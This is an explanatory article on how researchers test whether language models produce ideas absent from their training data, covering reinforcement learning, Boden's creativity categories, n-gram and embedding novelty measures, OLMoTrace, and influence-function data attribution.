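# Measuring whether AI models generate concepts absent from their training data

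## What would count as a concept absent from the training data?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, an ability it learns from a vast collection of existing writing. When it produces a good idea, it may have memorised the idea, reworded it, assembled it from several sources, or reached something that none of its sources contain. Researchers try to tell these cases apart using methods from machine learning, mathematics and the psychology of creativity. Forecasts of how soon AI systems could do research by themselves depend partly on which of these is happening, as do the tests that developers run on new models.

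### How training works

Developers start with a training corpus of web pages, books, scientific papers and program code, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first stage, pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average of −log p over the corpus, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum and one with 0.01 adds about 4.6, so lowering the average pulls the model's predictions towards the statistics of the corpus.

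Many models then go through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. This suits tasks whose outcome a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives passing software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores as examples. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, the checker scores each one, and an update makes the successful attempts more probable. In a common version called group-relative policy optimization, each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, so no attempt gets credit and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning patterns therefore provide no learning signal.

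After this stage, the model has learned from text that no person wrote. A trick that first appeared by chance in one of the model's attempts can become a regular part of its output and appear in an answer to a user months later. No search of human writing would find the trick, even though the model was trained on it. For models of this kind, the training distribution therefore has to include their own attempts.

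Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models before and after this training, allowing at least a thousand attempts per question in their main comparisons. One trained model solved 48 questions that its predecessor never solved, but failed on 175 that its predecessor had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the model could already reach 100% with 2,048 tries before training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a pretrained model write solutions to contest mathematics problems and substituted the reinforced model's choice at about 4% of tokens, which recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports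 that training on solvable sub-tasks builds reasoning paths the earlier model lacked. Wu's and Zhang's experiments used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems.

### Absent, outside and improbable

The training corpus is a finite sample from a wider source, the training distribution. Almost any long sentence about tomorrow's weather in a small town is absent from the corpus, but it is still ordinary. A text lies outside the distribution only if the source would almost never produce it, however much more text the developers collected from that source.

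Even that stronger condition can hold for something quite modest. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) gives an example with two factors. The training data cluster around the points (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and the model has to produce (a, a). This is like training a model on pictures of plain landscapes, landscapes with snow and landscapes with camels, then asking for a camel in the snow. The target is outside the training distribution, but it is also a combination of two familiar things. With 20 factors that are each on or off, 21 kinds of training picture leave more than a million such combinations unseen. A popular geometric definition has the same problem. Kimuya and his co-authors count a task as beyond the training data if it falls outside the convex hull of the examples, roughly the region inside a rubber band stretched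 around them. The point (a, a) lies outside the triangle formed by the other three points, so the camel in the snow would count as beyond the training data under this definition too.

The usual output layer of a language model, the softmax, gives every finite string a positive probability, so zero probability can't be the test of whether an idea is outside a model's distribution. The softmax turns each token's score z into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary, and e^z is positive for every finite z. Even an untrained model therefore gives positive probability to a correct proof of any provable theorem. Users often set the software to drop very improbable tokens, but that setting is weak evidence of what the model has learned. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on false statements by language models, says that a model innovates if it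 gives non-zero probability to outcomes missing from its corpus, which nearly every language model does all the time.

Wu and colleagues replace zero probability with a threshold. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s at one in a million and 8,192 attempts, the chance is about 0.8%, so an experimenter would almost certainly record a failure. "Outside" then means too improbable to reach with the attempts available, so the boundary moves as the number of attempts increases.

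### New to whom, and new in what way

Most of the vocabulary for sorting new ideas comes from the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone mending a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, but the girl still had to think of it. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody had it before.

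For a language model, an idea is "new to the maker" if it was absent from everything the model was trained on. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, study only this kind of novelty, because historical novelty is nearly impossible to validate outside a few areas such as open conjectures in mathematics. They add that the two kinds are converging as models are trained on more of what humanity has written. That is true of public text, but much knowledge is behind paywalls, in laboratory notebooks or in company files. A model that reaches such an idea unaided has invented something, even though someone else had the idea first. Researchers deliberately create this gap between training data and human knowledge when they train a model only on old text and check whether it reaches discoveries made later.

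Boden's other distinction concerns how the idea arises:

- Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a solar system.
- Exploration moves through an existing style of thought, a "conceptual space" with its own rules, and finds places nobody had visited. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) files move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo here.
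- Transformation changes the rules, so that ideas become possible that were unthinkable before. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) the example is Friedrich von Kekulé, who dropped the assumption that carbon atoms form open strings and proposed that benzene is a ring.

*On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) treated combination, exploration and transformation as successive levels and concluded that models trained on a given distribution could at most combine or explore. Boden herself gives reasons for caution about ranking them this way. Any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so someone has to judge whether a change is fundamental or minor. She also holds that most historically creative work by professional scientists and artists is exploration, so a test that credited a model only for transformation would set a standard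 that most good scientists never meet.

Novelty alone has little value, since a random string of letters is absent from every corpus. By far the most common definition of creativity requires both originality and usefulness, according to *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2019). Psychologists widely accept this definition, but it has been difficult to turn into a score, as Kim and Runco note in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Patent law adds that an invention must not be obvious to a person skilled in the field. A chip designed by an AI program had already met that condition by the 1980s.

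### One idea, five origins

Suppose a model, asked for a fast way to put numbers in order, gives this answer: cut the list in half, order each half the same way, then merge the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Programmers call this merge sort, and any real corpus contains it many times. If the model had been trained on a different corpus, the same answer could have had very different origins.

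| Origin | What the corpus holds | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The procedure in the same words or code | A verbatim match too long for coincidence |
| Reworded | The procedure in another language or notation | A passage whose steps match the model's one for one under different names |
| Carried over by analogy | No such sorting method, but an account of a sports league in which districts rank their players and regions merge the rankings | A source in another field with the same relations between its parts, no counterpart in computing, and signs that the source influenced the answer |
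| Combined from known parts | Merging two ordered lists in one text, solving problems by halving them in another | Each part present, the two together nowhere, and signs that both influenced the answer |
| No traceable parent | None of the above | Failed searches for the method, its parts and its cousins under several vocabularies, plus proof that the method works |

Signs of influence matter because a match in the corpus shows only that the model could have borrowed the idea. A person can independently come up with a short idea that someone else has already had, as Boden's schoolgirl did, and perhaps a model can do the same with an idea in a textbook. Coincidence remains a serious possibility unless the match is long and exact.

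Analogy is the easiest origin to claim after the fact. Boden treats it as a form of combination, but it has its own row because the evidence for it is different. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says that a real analogy maps relations between parts, and warns that models can connect almost any two concepts in a superficially attractive way. Investigators can do the same. Someone determined to find a source for merge sort will find one in card games, river systems or family trees, so a claim of analogy needs a detailed mapping.

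A famous human example of a new combination is Don Swanson's 1986 hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that one body of medical literature tied Raynaud's to thick blood, while another reported that fish oil thins blood. Both findings were already in print, but no publication had connected them.

A finding of "no traceable parent" is always provisional, since a failed search may mean only that the earlier work is badly indexed or uses unexpected terms. Having no traceable parent would also be an odd standard for models if people rarely meet it. William Harvey described the heart as a pump, which was already a familiar device, and Kekulé kept the carbon atoms but changed the shape of the chain. King proposes the fairer question of whether the system made a non-trivial contribution that changed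 what people could predict, explain or do.

### Strings, statements, methods, concepts

Tests of novelty disagree partly because they measure different things. The lowest-level test counts the n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) in an output that never occur in the corpus, but the count is very weak evidence of new ideas. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), a sampling method that pushed a model away from probable words roughly doubled the number of new 4-grams. In a separate small test in the same paper, with about 15 ideas per condition, another model rated the ideas from improbable prompts no more novel than those from a typical prompt. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares meanings instead of wording, which catches paraphrases, but it presents its scores as relative indicators, not as proof of where a text came from.

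The next level up is the statement. "Merge sort ordered the parish register in four seconds" may be a new statement, and possibly a true one, but it contains no new idea about sorting. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) uses the single claim as its unit because even experts find whole research proposals hard to judge and often disagree about them. Methods are the level above statements. Merge sort, for example, is the same method in any programming language.

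Concepts are the hardest to define. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to describe an alien creature, counts a feature as structurally novel if it differs in kind from the same feature in familiar examples. Nine eyes would only be an unusual number of a known organ, but an unheard-of way of sensing the world would differ in kind. In science, King describes inventing concepts that are missing from a problem's starting vocabulary, and holds that a new concept is justified only if it compresses observations, supports correct predictions and survives experiment. A result at one level does not carry over to another, because a model can write thousands of new strings about an old method and could introduce a new concept in familiar phrases.

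### Rival explanations

At any level, an impressive output has four possible explanations besides invention. The most familiar is contamination, which means that the answer, or something close to it, was in the training data. Testing a model on findings published after its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data are meant to end) reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a conference abstract or forum post may have revealed the result before the paper appeared.

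Many systems search the web or a document store while they work, so a concept absent from the training data may still come from something the system retrieved. The experimenter has to disable retrieval or log everything the system opens.

Human hints are harder to log. People choose the problem, phrase the prompt, pick the best of many outputs and repair mistakes. King wants such interventions classified by importance, since replacing a bottle of reagent matters less than supplying the decisive insight. Selection is easy to overlook. Boden describes programs that evolved striking coloured images by randomly changing their own rules, while a person chose the most pleasing images in each generation.

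The last rival explanation is brute search. A system that tries enough candidates against an automatic checker will eventually find some that pass, and these may well be new to humanity. But success after a million attempts is weaker evidence of the model's ability than success after ten. A report of a machine discovery should therefore give the number of attempts and the result of a blind search with the same checker and budget.

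## Can a model's output be searched for in its training text?

When developers publish a model's training corpus, researchers can test for copying by searching the corpus for the model's output. This is possible for a few families of open models, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. The companies behind the strongest commercial models keep their training data secret, so nearly all the results below concern open models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters.

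### Counting unseen runs of words

The simplest method cuts the output into n-grams and checks whether each one occurs anywhere in the corpus. Suppose the corpus contains only two sentences, "She cut the list in half" and "Snap the beans in half then sort them", and a model writes "Cut the list in half then sort". The model's seven words contain four 4-grams. Three of them are in the corpus: "cut the list in", "the list in half" and "in half then sort". The fourth, "list in half then", is not, so 25% of the 4-grams are unseen. Repeating the count for every n gives a profile:

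| n | n-grams in the output | Unseen | Share unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Real profiles have the same shape. Nearly every two-word phrase has appeared somewhere before and nearly every twenty-word phrase has not, so the count distinguishes texts at only a few phrase lengths in between.

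Real corpora are too long to read through for each lookup, so the software first builds an index. One kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore adjacent in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the section it has left to search. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched 4.2 trillion tokens of one model's training text. Finding a place in a list of that length takes about 42 halvings.

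The other common index is an automaton, a network of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a token. Every run of tokens in the corpus is a path through the network. The program reads the output one token at a time and follows the arrows. When no arrow fits, it drops tokens from the front of the current run until one does. In the example, the program gets as far as "cut the list in half", finds no arrow for "then", drops "cut the list", and continues with "in half then". A single pass gives the length of the longest match ending at each token, and these lengths give the counts for all values of n.

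### From RAVEN to OLMoTrace

*How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy et al., 2023), an early systematic study, used a set of analyses called RAVEN to compare text from four models, including GPT-2, with human writing from each model's test set. The models' text was substantially less novel than the human text in local structure, such as pairs of grammatically linked words, but at least as novel in larger structures, such as the form of a whole sentence. The models also sometimes copied long passages from their training data, including some of more than 1,000 words.

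Merrill, Smith and Elazar, in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, built an automaton, inspired by genome indexing, whose search time does not grow with the corpus. They found that text from the Pythia models was more novel than human text for runs of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones, almost the reverse of RAVEN's pattern. Their earlier workshop paper, *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models*, had reported that n-grams from plain sampling tended to be more novel than those in held-out text. Whether models copy more than people do seems to depend a good deal on the models, the human text and the length of the n-grams.

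*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) turns the lookup into a creativity score. Its Creativity Index measures how much of a text someone could reassemble from snippets of existing web text. For each minimum snippet length L in a range, it takes the share of words not covered by any matching snippet of at least L words, then adds up these shares. In the example above, with L = 4, the three matching snippets cover all seven words, so the uncovered share is zero. With L = 5, only "cut the list in half" matches, which leaves two words of seven, or 29%. The search also accepts near-verbatim matches. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models on average, and alignment (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant) lowered the models' scores by an average of 30.1%.

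OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues released in 2025, lets an ordinary user search OLMo's training data for text from a reply within seconds, whereas the measurements above were made for research on batches of text. For each position in the reply, it finds the longest run of words starting there that occurs verbatim in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones and keeps those made of rarer words, because a match on "at the end of the" would not help the user. It then fetches documents that contain the remaining runs, ranks them by relevance to the conversation, and highlights the matches so the user can click through to the source.

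Even a long match doesn't show which document the model learned the words from, since the same passage may occur in hundreds of documents. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* notes that n-gram search can be run at scale but doesn't support causal claims. Estimating whether a given document changed the model's answer requires other tools, such as influence functions.

### Combining originality with quality

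Random words would get a nearly perfect score on any of these counts. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, therefore combine the share of unseen n-grams, which they call originality, with a rating of quality between 0 and 1. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean of the two:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

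The harmonic mean of originality and quality stays close to the smaller number, so a text has to do reasonably well on both to score well. A text with an originality of 0.4 and a quality of 0.8 gets (2 × 0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.53. Gibberish with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.05 gets about 0.10, as does a fine poem copied almost word for word, with an originality of 0.05 and a quality of 1. An ordinary average would give both of them 0.525.

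The models came from three open families: Pythia, OLMo and the newer OLMo-2. They had to complete stories, write poetry and solve practical problems using everyday objects in unusual ways. The paper's first version, *Beyond Memorization*, covers only Pythia and OLMo and describes the procedure in detail. Each model answered 250 prompts per task. The researchers searched the pretraining text for runs of 4, 5 and 6 tokens from the answers, and for OLMo they also searched the text used in later tuning. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the answers' quality. Its ratings correlated moderately with those of human annotators (0.53 to 0.62).

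Larger models scored higher on novelty, mainly because their answers were better. On the practical problems in the paper's first version, going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised OLMo's quality from 0.28 to 0.46, while its share of unseen 5-grams hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.52. In the final version, Padmakumar and colleagues extended the comparison to 32 billion parameters and again attributed the gain to quality. A larger model's higher novelty score may therefore reflect only better answers, not a larger share of unfamiliar phrases.

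Post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining, also raised the scores. On poetry, it raised OLMo-7B's quality from 0.39 to 0.62 and its share of unseen 5-grams from 0.41 to 0.71. The final version, which covers more models and uses better quality judgments, attributes the general improvement to higher quality. By contrast, the gain from replacing OLMo with OLMo-2 at the same 7-billion-parameter size came from originality.

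The rise in originality after tuning conflicts with the Creativity Index, which fell after alignment. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the choice of corpus may explain this, since they searched the models' own training data and Lu and colleagues searched a large collection of web text. In Padmakumar and colleagues' results, the share of unseen 5-grams varied with the corpus. For the reference solutions to the practical problems, 60% of 5-grams were unseen in Dolma, OLMo's corpus, but 75% of the 5-grams in the same solutions were unseen in the Pile, which Pythia was trained on.

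Changing the prompt or the sampling had much smaller effects. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely, steadily increased originality, but beyond some point quality fell so far that the combined score dropped. Another test used "denial prompting", which lists the concepts in a model's earlier answers and instructs it not to reuse them. After three rounds on the story task, the share of unseen 6-grams had risen from 0.68 to 0.73 and quality had fallen from 0.85 to 0.74. On the practical problems, asking for original answers reduced the share of unseen 5-grams from 0.56 to 0.52 and quality from 0.62 to 0.55.

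The first version of the paper concluded that text from language models is less novel than human writing, but the final version limits this claim to some models before post-training. The first version also took its reference stories from TinyStories, a dataset that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so its story task compared two kinds of machine text.

### Searching by meaning

A model can avoid every long n-gram match by rewording what it learned. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* deals with this by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that another neural network computes from a passage, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The paper defines the novelty of an output y as its distance from the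 nearest passage d in the corpus, where φ stands for the embedding:

novelty = the smallest value of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) over all passages d

If the closest passage has a cosine of 0.85, the novelty is 0.15.

The paper applies this method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two small model families with public corpora. It splits the corpora into overlapping passages of 512 tokens and computes an embedding for each. Computing the embeddings took most of the roughly 8,000 hours used on a high-end graphics processor and produced about 20 terabytes of data. For each output, the system retrieves the 100 nearest passages. A slower, more precise model then compares pieces of the output with pieces of those passages token by token and keeps the best match. The paper repeats this comparison for pieces of 50 to 500 tokens.

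The raw scores are hard to interpret because even human text that is certainly missing from the corpus resembles something in it. The paper therefore divides each score by the median score of such human text at the same length. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as comparable human writing, and a lower result means it is more novel. For free writing, the human baseline comes from 1,210 Reddit and scientific documents.

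When continuing the first 1,000 tokens of one of these documents, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Without a document to continue, the models produced text closer to their training text, though the similarity fell as the output got longer. The output also resembled the corpus over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had found, which would be expected if models often reword their training text.

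The next test used benchmark questions and counted only answers that passed a correctness check. Answers to school mathematics questions were close to the corpus, since there are few ways to set out a short calculation. Answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were further away. The SmolLM2 models with 360 million parameters gave more novel answers than those with 1.7 billion, the opposite of the size effect that Padmakumar and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because larger models in the Padmakumar study gained mainly through quality, which the semantic score leaves out. The semantic comparison is limited, though, because the untuned small model got 40 mathematics answers right and the untuned large one got 394, so their scores come from different sets of questions.

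Models tuned to follow instructions also scored as more novel than their untuned versions. The paper takes this as evidence that tuning teaches them to compose answers in new ways, but its examples suggest that the tuned models may have scored higher with answers that were not new. Asked how many people were in its family, the tuned model replied that as an AI it had no personal experiences. This scored 0.52, which counts as very novel. The paper acknowledges that the score was high because the model had learned the reply during tuning, while the index covers only pretraining text. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the tuned model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. That answer passed the correctness check, even though the benchmark's own answer is that gum passes through, and the question was written to catch an old warning close to the one the model gave.

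One person compared 149 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their choice of the more novel answer matched the metric's in 83% of cases. When a different set of human answers was used as the baseline, the main trends held but the order of the two tuned SmolLM2 models reversed. The method is therefore better suited to comparing large batches of text than to judging a single answer.

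### Old ideas, nonsense and familiar words

Both kinds of search measure how far an output is from existing text, which can overstate or understate how new its concepts are. Suppose a corpus contains "Cut the list in half then sort each half", and a model writes "Divide the array at its midpoint and order both parts". The two sentences give the same instruction but share no pair of neighbouring words. Translation into another language would have the same effect. An n-gram count treats such restatements as new, and models are very good at producing them.

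Nonsense also gets a high score. Saakyan and colleagues measured how often this happens in fiction. They took 50 passages from *New Yorker* stories and had two OLMo models write 50 more on the same subjects. Professional writers, three for each passage, judged short expressions, which counted as creative if they made sense alone, made sense in context and seemed original. A small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 had to rely on the writers' judgments because nobody outside the companies can search those models' training data.

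N-gram novelty is scored by finding, for each word, the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus, then counting how often the word comes next. If "in half then" occurs 200 times and "sort" follows it 4 times, "sort" gets a probability of 2%. An expression full of improbable words gets a high novelty score. An increase of one standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But among the quarter of expressions with the highest scores, about 91% of the judgments were that the expression was not creative, partly because the writers called expressions original in only about 7% of ratings overall. Some high-scoring expressions made little sense in context, such as GPT-5's phrase about "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". In text from the OLMo models, though not in human text, more novel wording was also less likely to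 make sense in context.

The opposite error was common too. About a quarter of the expressions that a writer judged creative had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". Its words and their order are ordinary, but a writer admired what it foreshadowed in the story. The same error can occur with methods. In the two-sentence corpus at the start of this section, neither sentence describes sorting a list by halving it, since one is about shortening a list and the other is about beans. The model's sentence could be the beginning of merge sort, but 75% of its 4-grams are already in the corpus. N-gram counts are probably an even worse guide in science than in fiction, because in fiction the wording is a large part of what is new.

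Embedding search finds many of the paraphrases that text matching misses, but nonsense still scores as novel because it is far from everything in the corpus in both meaning and wording. Filtering for correct answers helps on benchmarks, but open-ended writing has no answer key. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* removed incoherent texts by hand from samples of 50 per model. This discarded between 0% and 16% of the texts, and the trends stayed the same.

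The semantic score also does not reliably reflect the method used in an answer. One of the paper's mathematics questions asks how long a car at half of 60 miles an hour takes to cover 480 miles. Two versions of SmolLM2 both divided 60 by 2 and then 480 by 30, in almost the same words. One answer scored 1.31 and the other 0.73, so a small difference in phrasing put the same solution on opposite sides of the human baseline for novelty. The score could also fail to detect a new method, because a proof with one decisive new step in a page of routine algebra would probably have an embedding close to those of many ordinary proofs.

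Searching for the nearest single passage also works badly for ideas with distant or multiple sources. If a model combined findings from two papers, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, the score would show that the answer was some distance from each paper, but not that the two together supplied everything in it. Analogies are even harder to trace, because embeddings largely reflect subject matter. If a model had taken merge sort from an account of a sports league's rankings, the account's embedding would be close to those of other passages about sport, and a search based on an answer about sorting numbers would probably never retrieve it.

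## Can an idea be traced through the model to the examples behind it?

Text search finds training passages that resemble a model's output in wording (as with n-grams and OLMoTrace) or in meaning. Data attribution instead estimates which training examples made the output more likely, so it could in principle find a source that looks nothing like the output. If a model had taken merge sort from an account of a sports league, deleting that account and retraining should make the model less likely to produce merge sort, even though the account never mentions sorting numbers.

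### Retraining without one example

A researcher could directly measure a document's effect on an answer by training one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without that document, then comparing the probabilities the two models give to the answer. The difference is the document's leave-one-out effect. Ranking a million documents this way would take a million extra training runs, which nobody can afford for a large language model. An influence function estimates the results of those runs using only the model trained on the whole corpus. Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

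The derivation starts by changing a document's weight slightly instead of deleting it. Let θ be the model's parameters, n the number of training examples, and L(z) the loss on example z, which for a language model is minus the log-probability it gives to the text. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, and at the lowest point the average loss has a slope of zero. Giving z a small extra weight ε adds a slope of ε∇L(z), where the gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes as each parameter increases. The parameters then have to move by some amount Δ to bring the total slope back to zero. This movement changes the slope of the average loss by about HΔ, where H (the Hessian) is a table of curvatures, which shows how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. Setting HΔ + ε∇L(z) to zero gives

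Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In the average, z had a weight of 1/n, so deleting it means setting ε to −1/n. If f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, then

change in f when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- The gradient of the example, ∇L(z), describes how z was pulling on the parameters.
- The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, converts that pull into a movement. Where the curvature is high, the other examples hold a parameter firmly in place and removing z hardly moves it.
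- The gradient of the output, ∇f, converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the answer.

Suppose a model predicts the length of a bus trip from the number of stops, using a single parameter θ, the minutes per stop. It learns from four trips. Two had one stop and took 2 minutes each, and the other two had two stops and took 5 and 8 minutes. If the loss is half the squared error, the best θ is 3, so the model predicts 15 minutes for a trip with five stops. The average curvature of the loss is 2.5, and the gradient of the output is 5, because each extra minute per stop adds five minutes to the prediction. For the 8-minute trip, the gradient of the loss is −4, so the formula gives ¼ × 5 × (1/2.5) × (−4) = −2.

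| Training trip | Gradient of its loss | Estimated change in the prediction if removed | Actual change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stop, 2 minutes | 1 | +0.5 | +0.56 |
| 1 stop, 2 minutes | 1 | +0.5 | +0.56 |
| 2 stops, 5 minutes | 2 | +1 | +1.67 |
| 2 stops, 8 minutes | −4 | −2 | −3.33 |

The estimates rank the trips correctly and identify the slow trip as the main reason the prediction is so high. They are too small for the two-stop trips because removing one of these trips also removes 40% of the total curvature, which the formula ignores. This error nearly disappears in a corpus of millions of documents, but applying the formula to language models introduces others.

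### Shortcuts for large models

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to compute influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and approximates the curvature within each layer using two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 281 trillion entries with about 34 million. Other methods compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, or leave out the curvature and compare the directions of the two gradients.

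The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum, but developers usually stop training language models earlier. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret an influence score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence.

Grosse and colleagues found that in larger models, the influential training examples were more abstractly related to the output, which is encouraging for tracing ideas and not just phrases. But they also found that influence fell almost to zero when the order of the key phrases was flipped. A text that mentions a discovery and then its discoverer may therefore show almost no measured influence on an answer that names the discoverer first.

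### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to investigate whether models retrieve the answers to reasoning questions or work them out. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also had to do two-step arithmetic, and the larger had to solve linear equations. Ranking an entire pretraining corpus for one question takes about as much compute as pretraining, so the researchers scored a sample of 5 million documents containing 2.5 billion tokens.

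The 500 documents ranked most influential contained the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents ranked outside the top 500, so gaps in the sample don't fully explain the lower figures.

The influential documents for reasoning questions more often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one question predicted its influence on the same type of question with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, and neither did control questions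 that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation seemed to come from the formatting of the steps, though most came from the procedure.

Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. Yet for the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it. They also say the concentration may be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated reasoning question was unrelated to it.

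The models might still rely on a few rare documents that the random sample missed, which would support the opposite conclusion. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the documents that ranked highly were clearly relevant and the questions involved very simple arithmetic. I see no reason to doubt that for subtraction and slopes, but the argument would be much weaker for an advanced proof, where one obscure paper could supply the decisive step.

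### Checks against retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is to delete random parts of the training data, retrain the model, and compare the changes in its outputs with those the method predicted. The rank correlation between the two, called the linear datamodeling score, is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. Many methods do badly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed consistently poorly in most settings. They blamed approximation errors, uncertain convergence, and that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

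The best scores come from a method that avoids approximating the curvature. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how the final output responds to each example's weight. It also fixes the starting parameters and data order, because two runs on identical data otherwise produce different models. When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune a model with 2 billion parameters, *MAGIC*'s predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while older methods did no better than chance. Accuracy falls as the deletions get larger, and analysing each answer takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by analysing weighted mixtures of many answers in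 each backward pass, but its largest language model had only 92 million parameters.

Attributing a model's outputs to its pretraining data is much harder. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) trained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters and compared several attribution methods. Their own method learns small adjustments to the model's internal signals that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data, then works out which examples would explain the pattern. It scored highest at every model size, but its correlations were only 0.16 to 0.18, so even its most appealing individual results need caution. In one, the method traced the structure of a flawed proof that the square root of 2 is irrational to training documents that proved the same thing about the square root and cube root of 3. When the model that wrote the proof continued a sentence about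 humans trying to shut it down, the method traced its continuation to advice for contractors during a US government shutdown.

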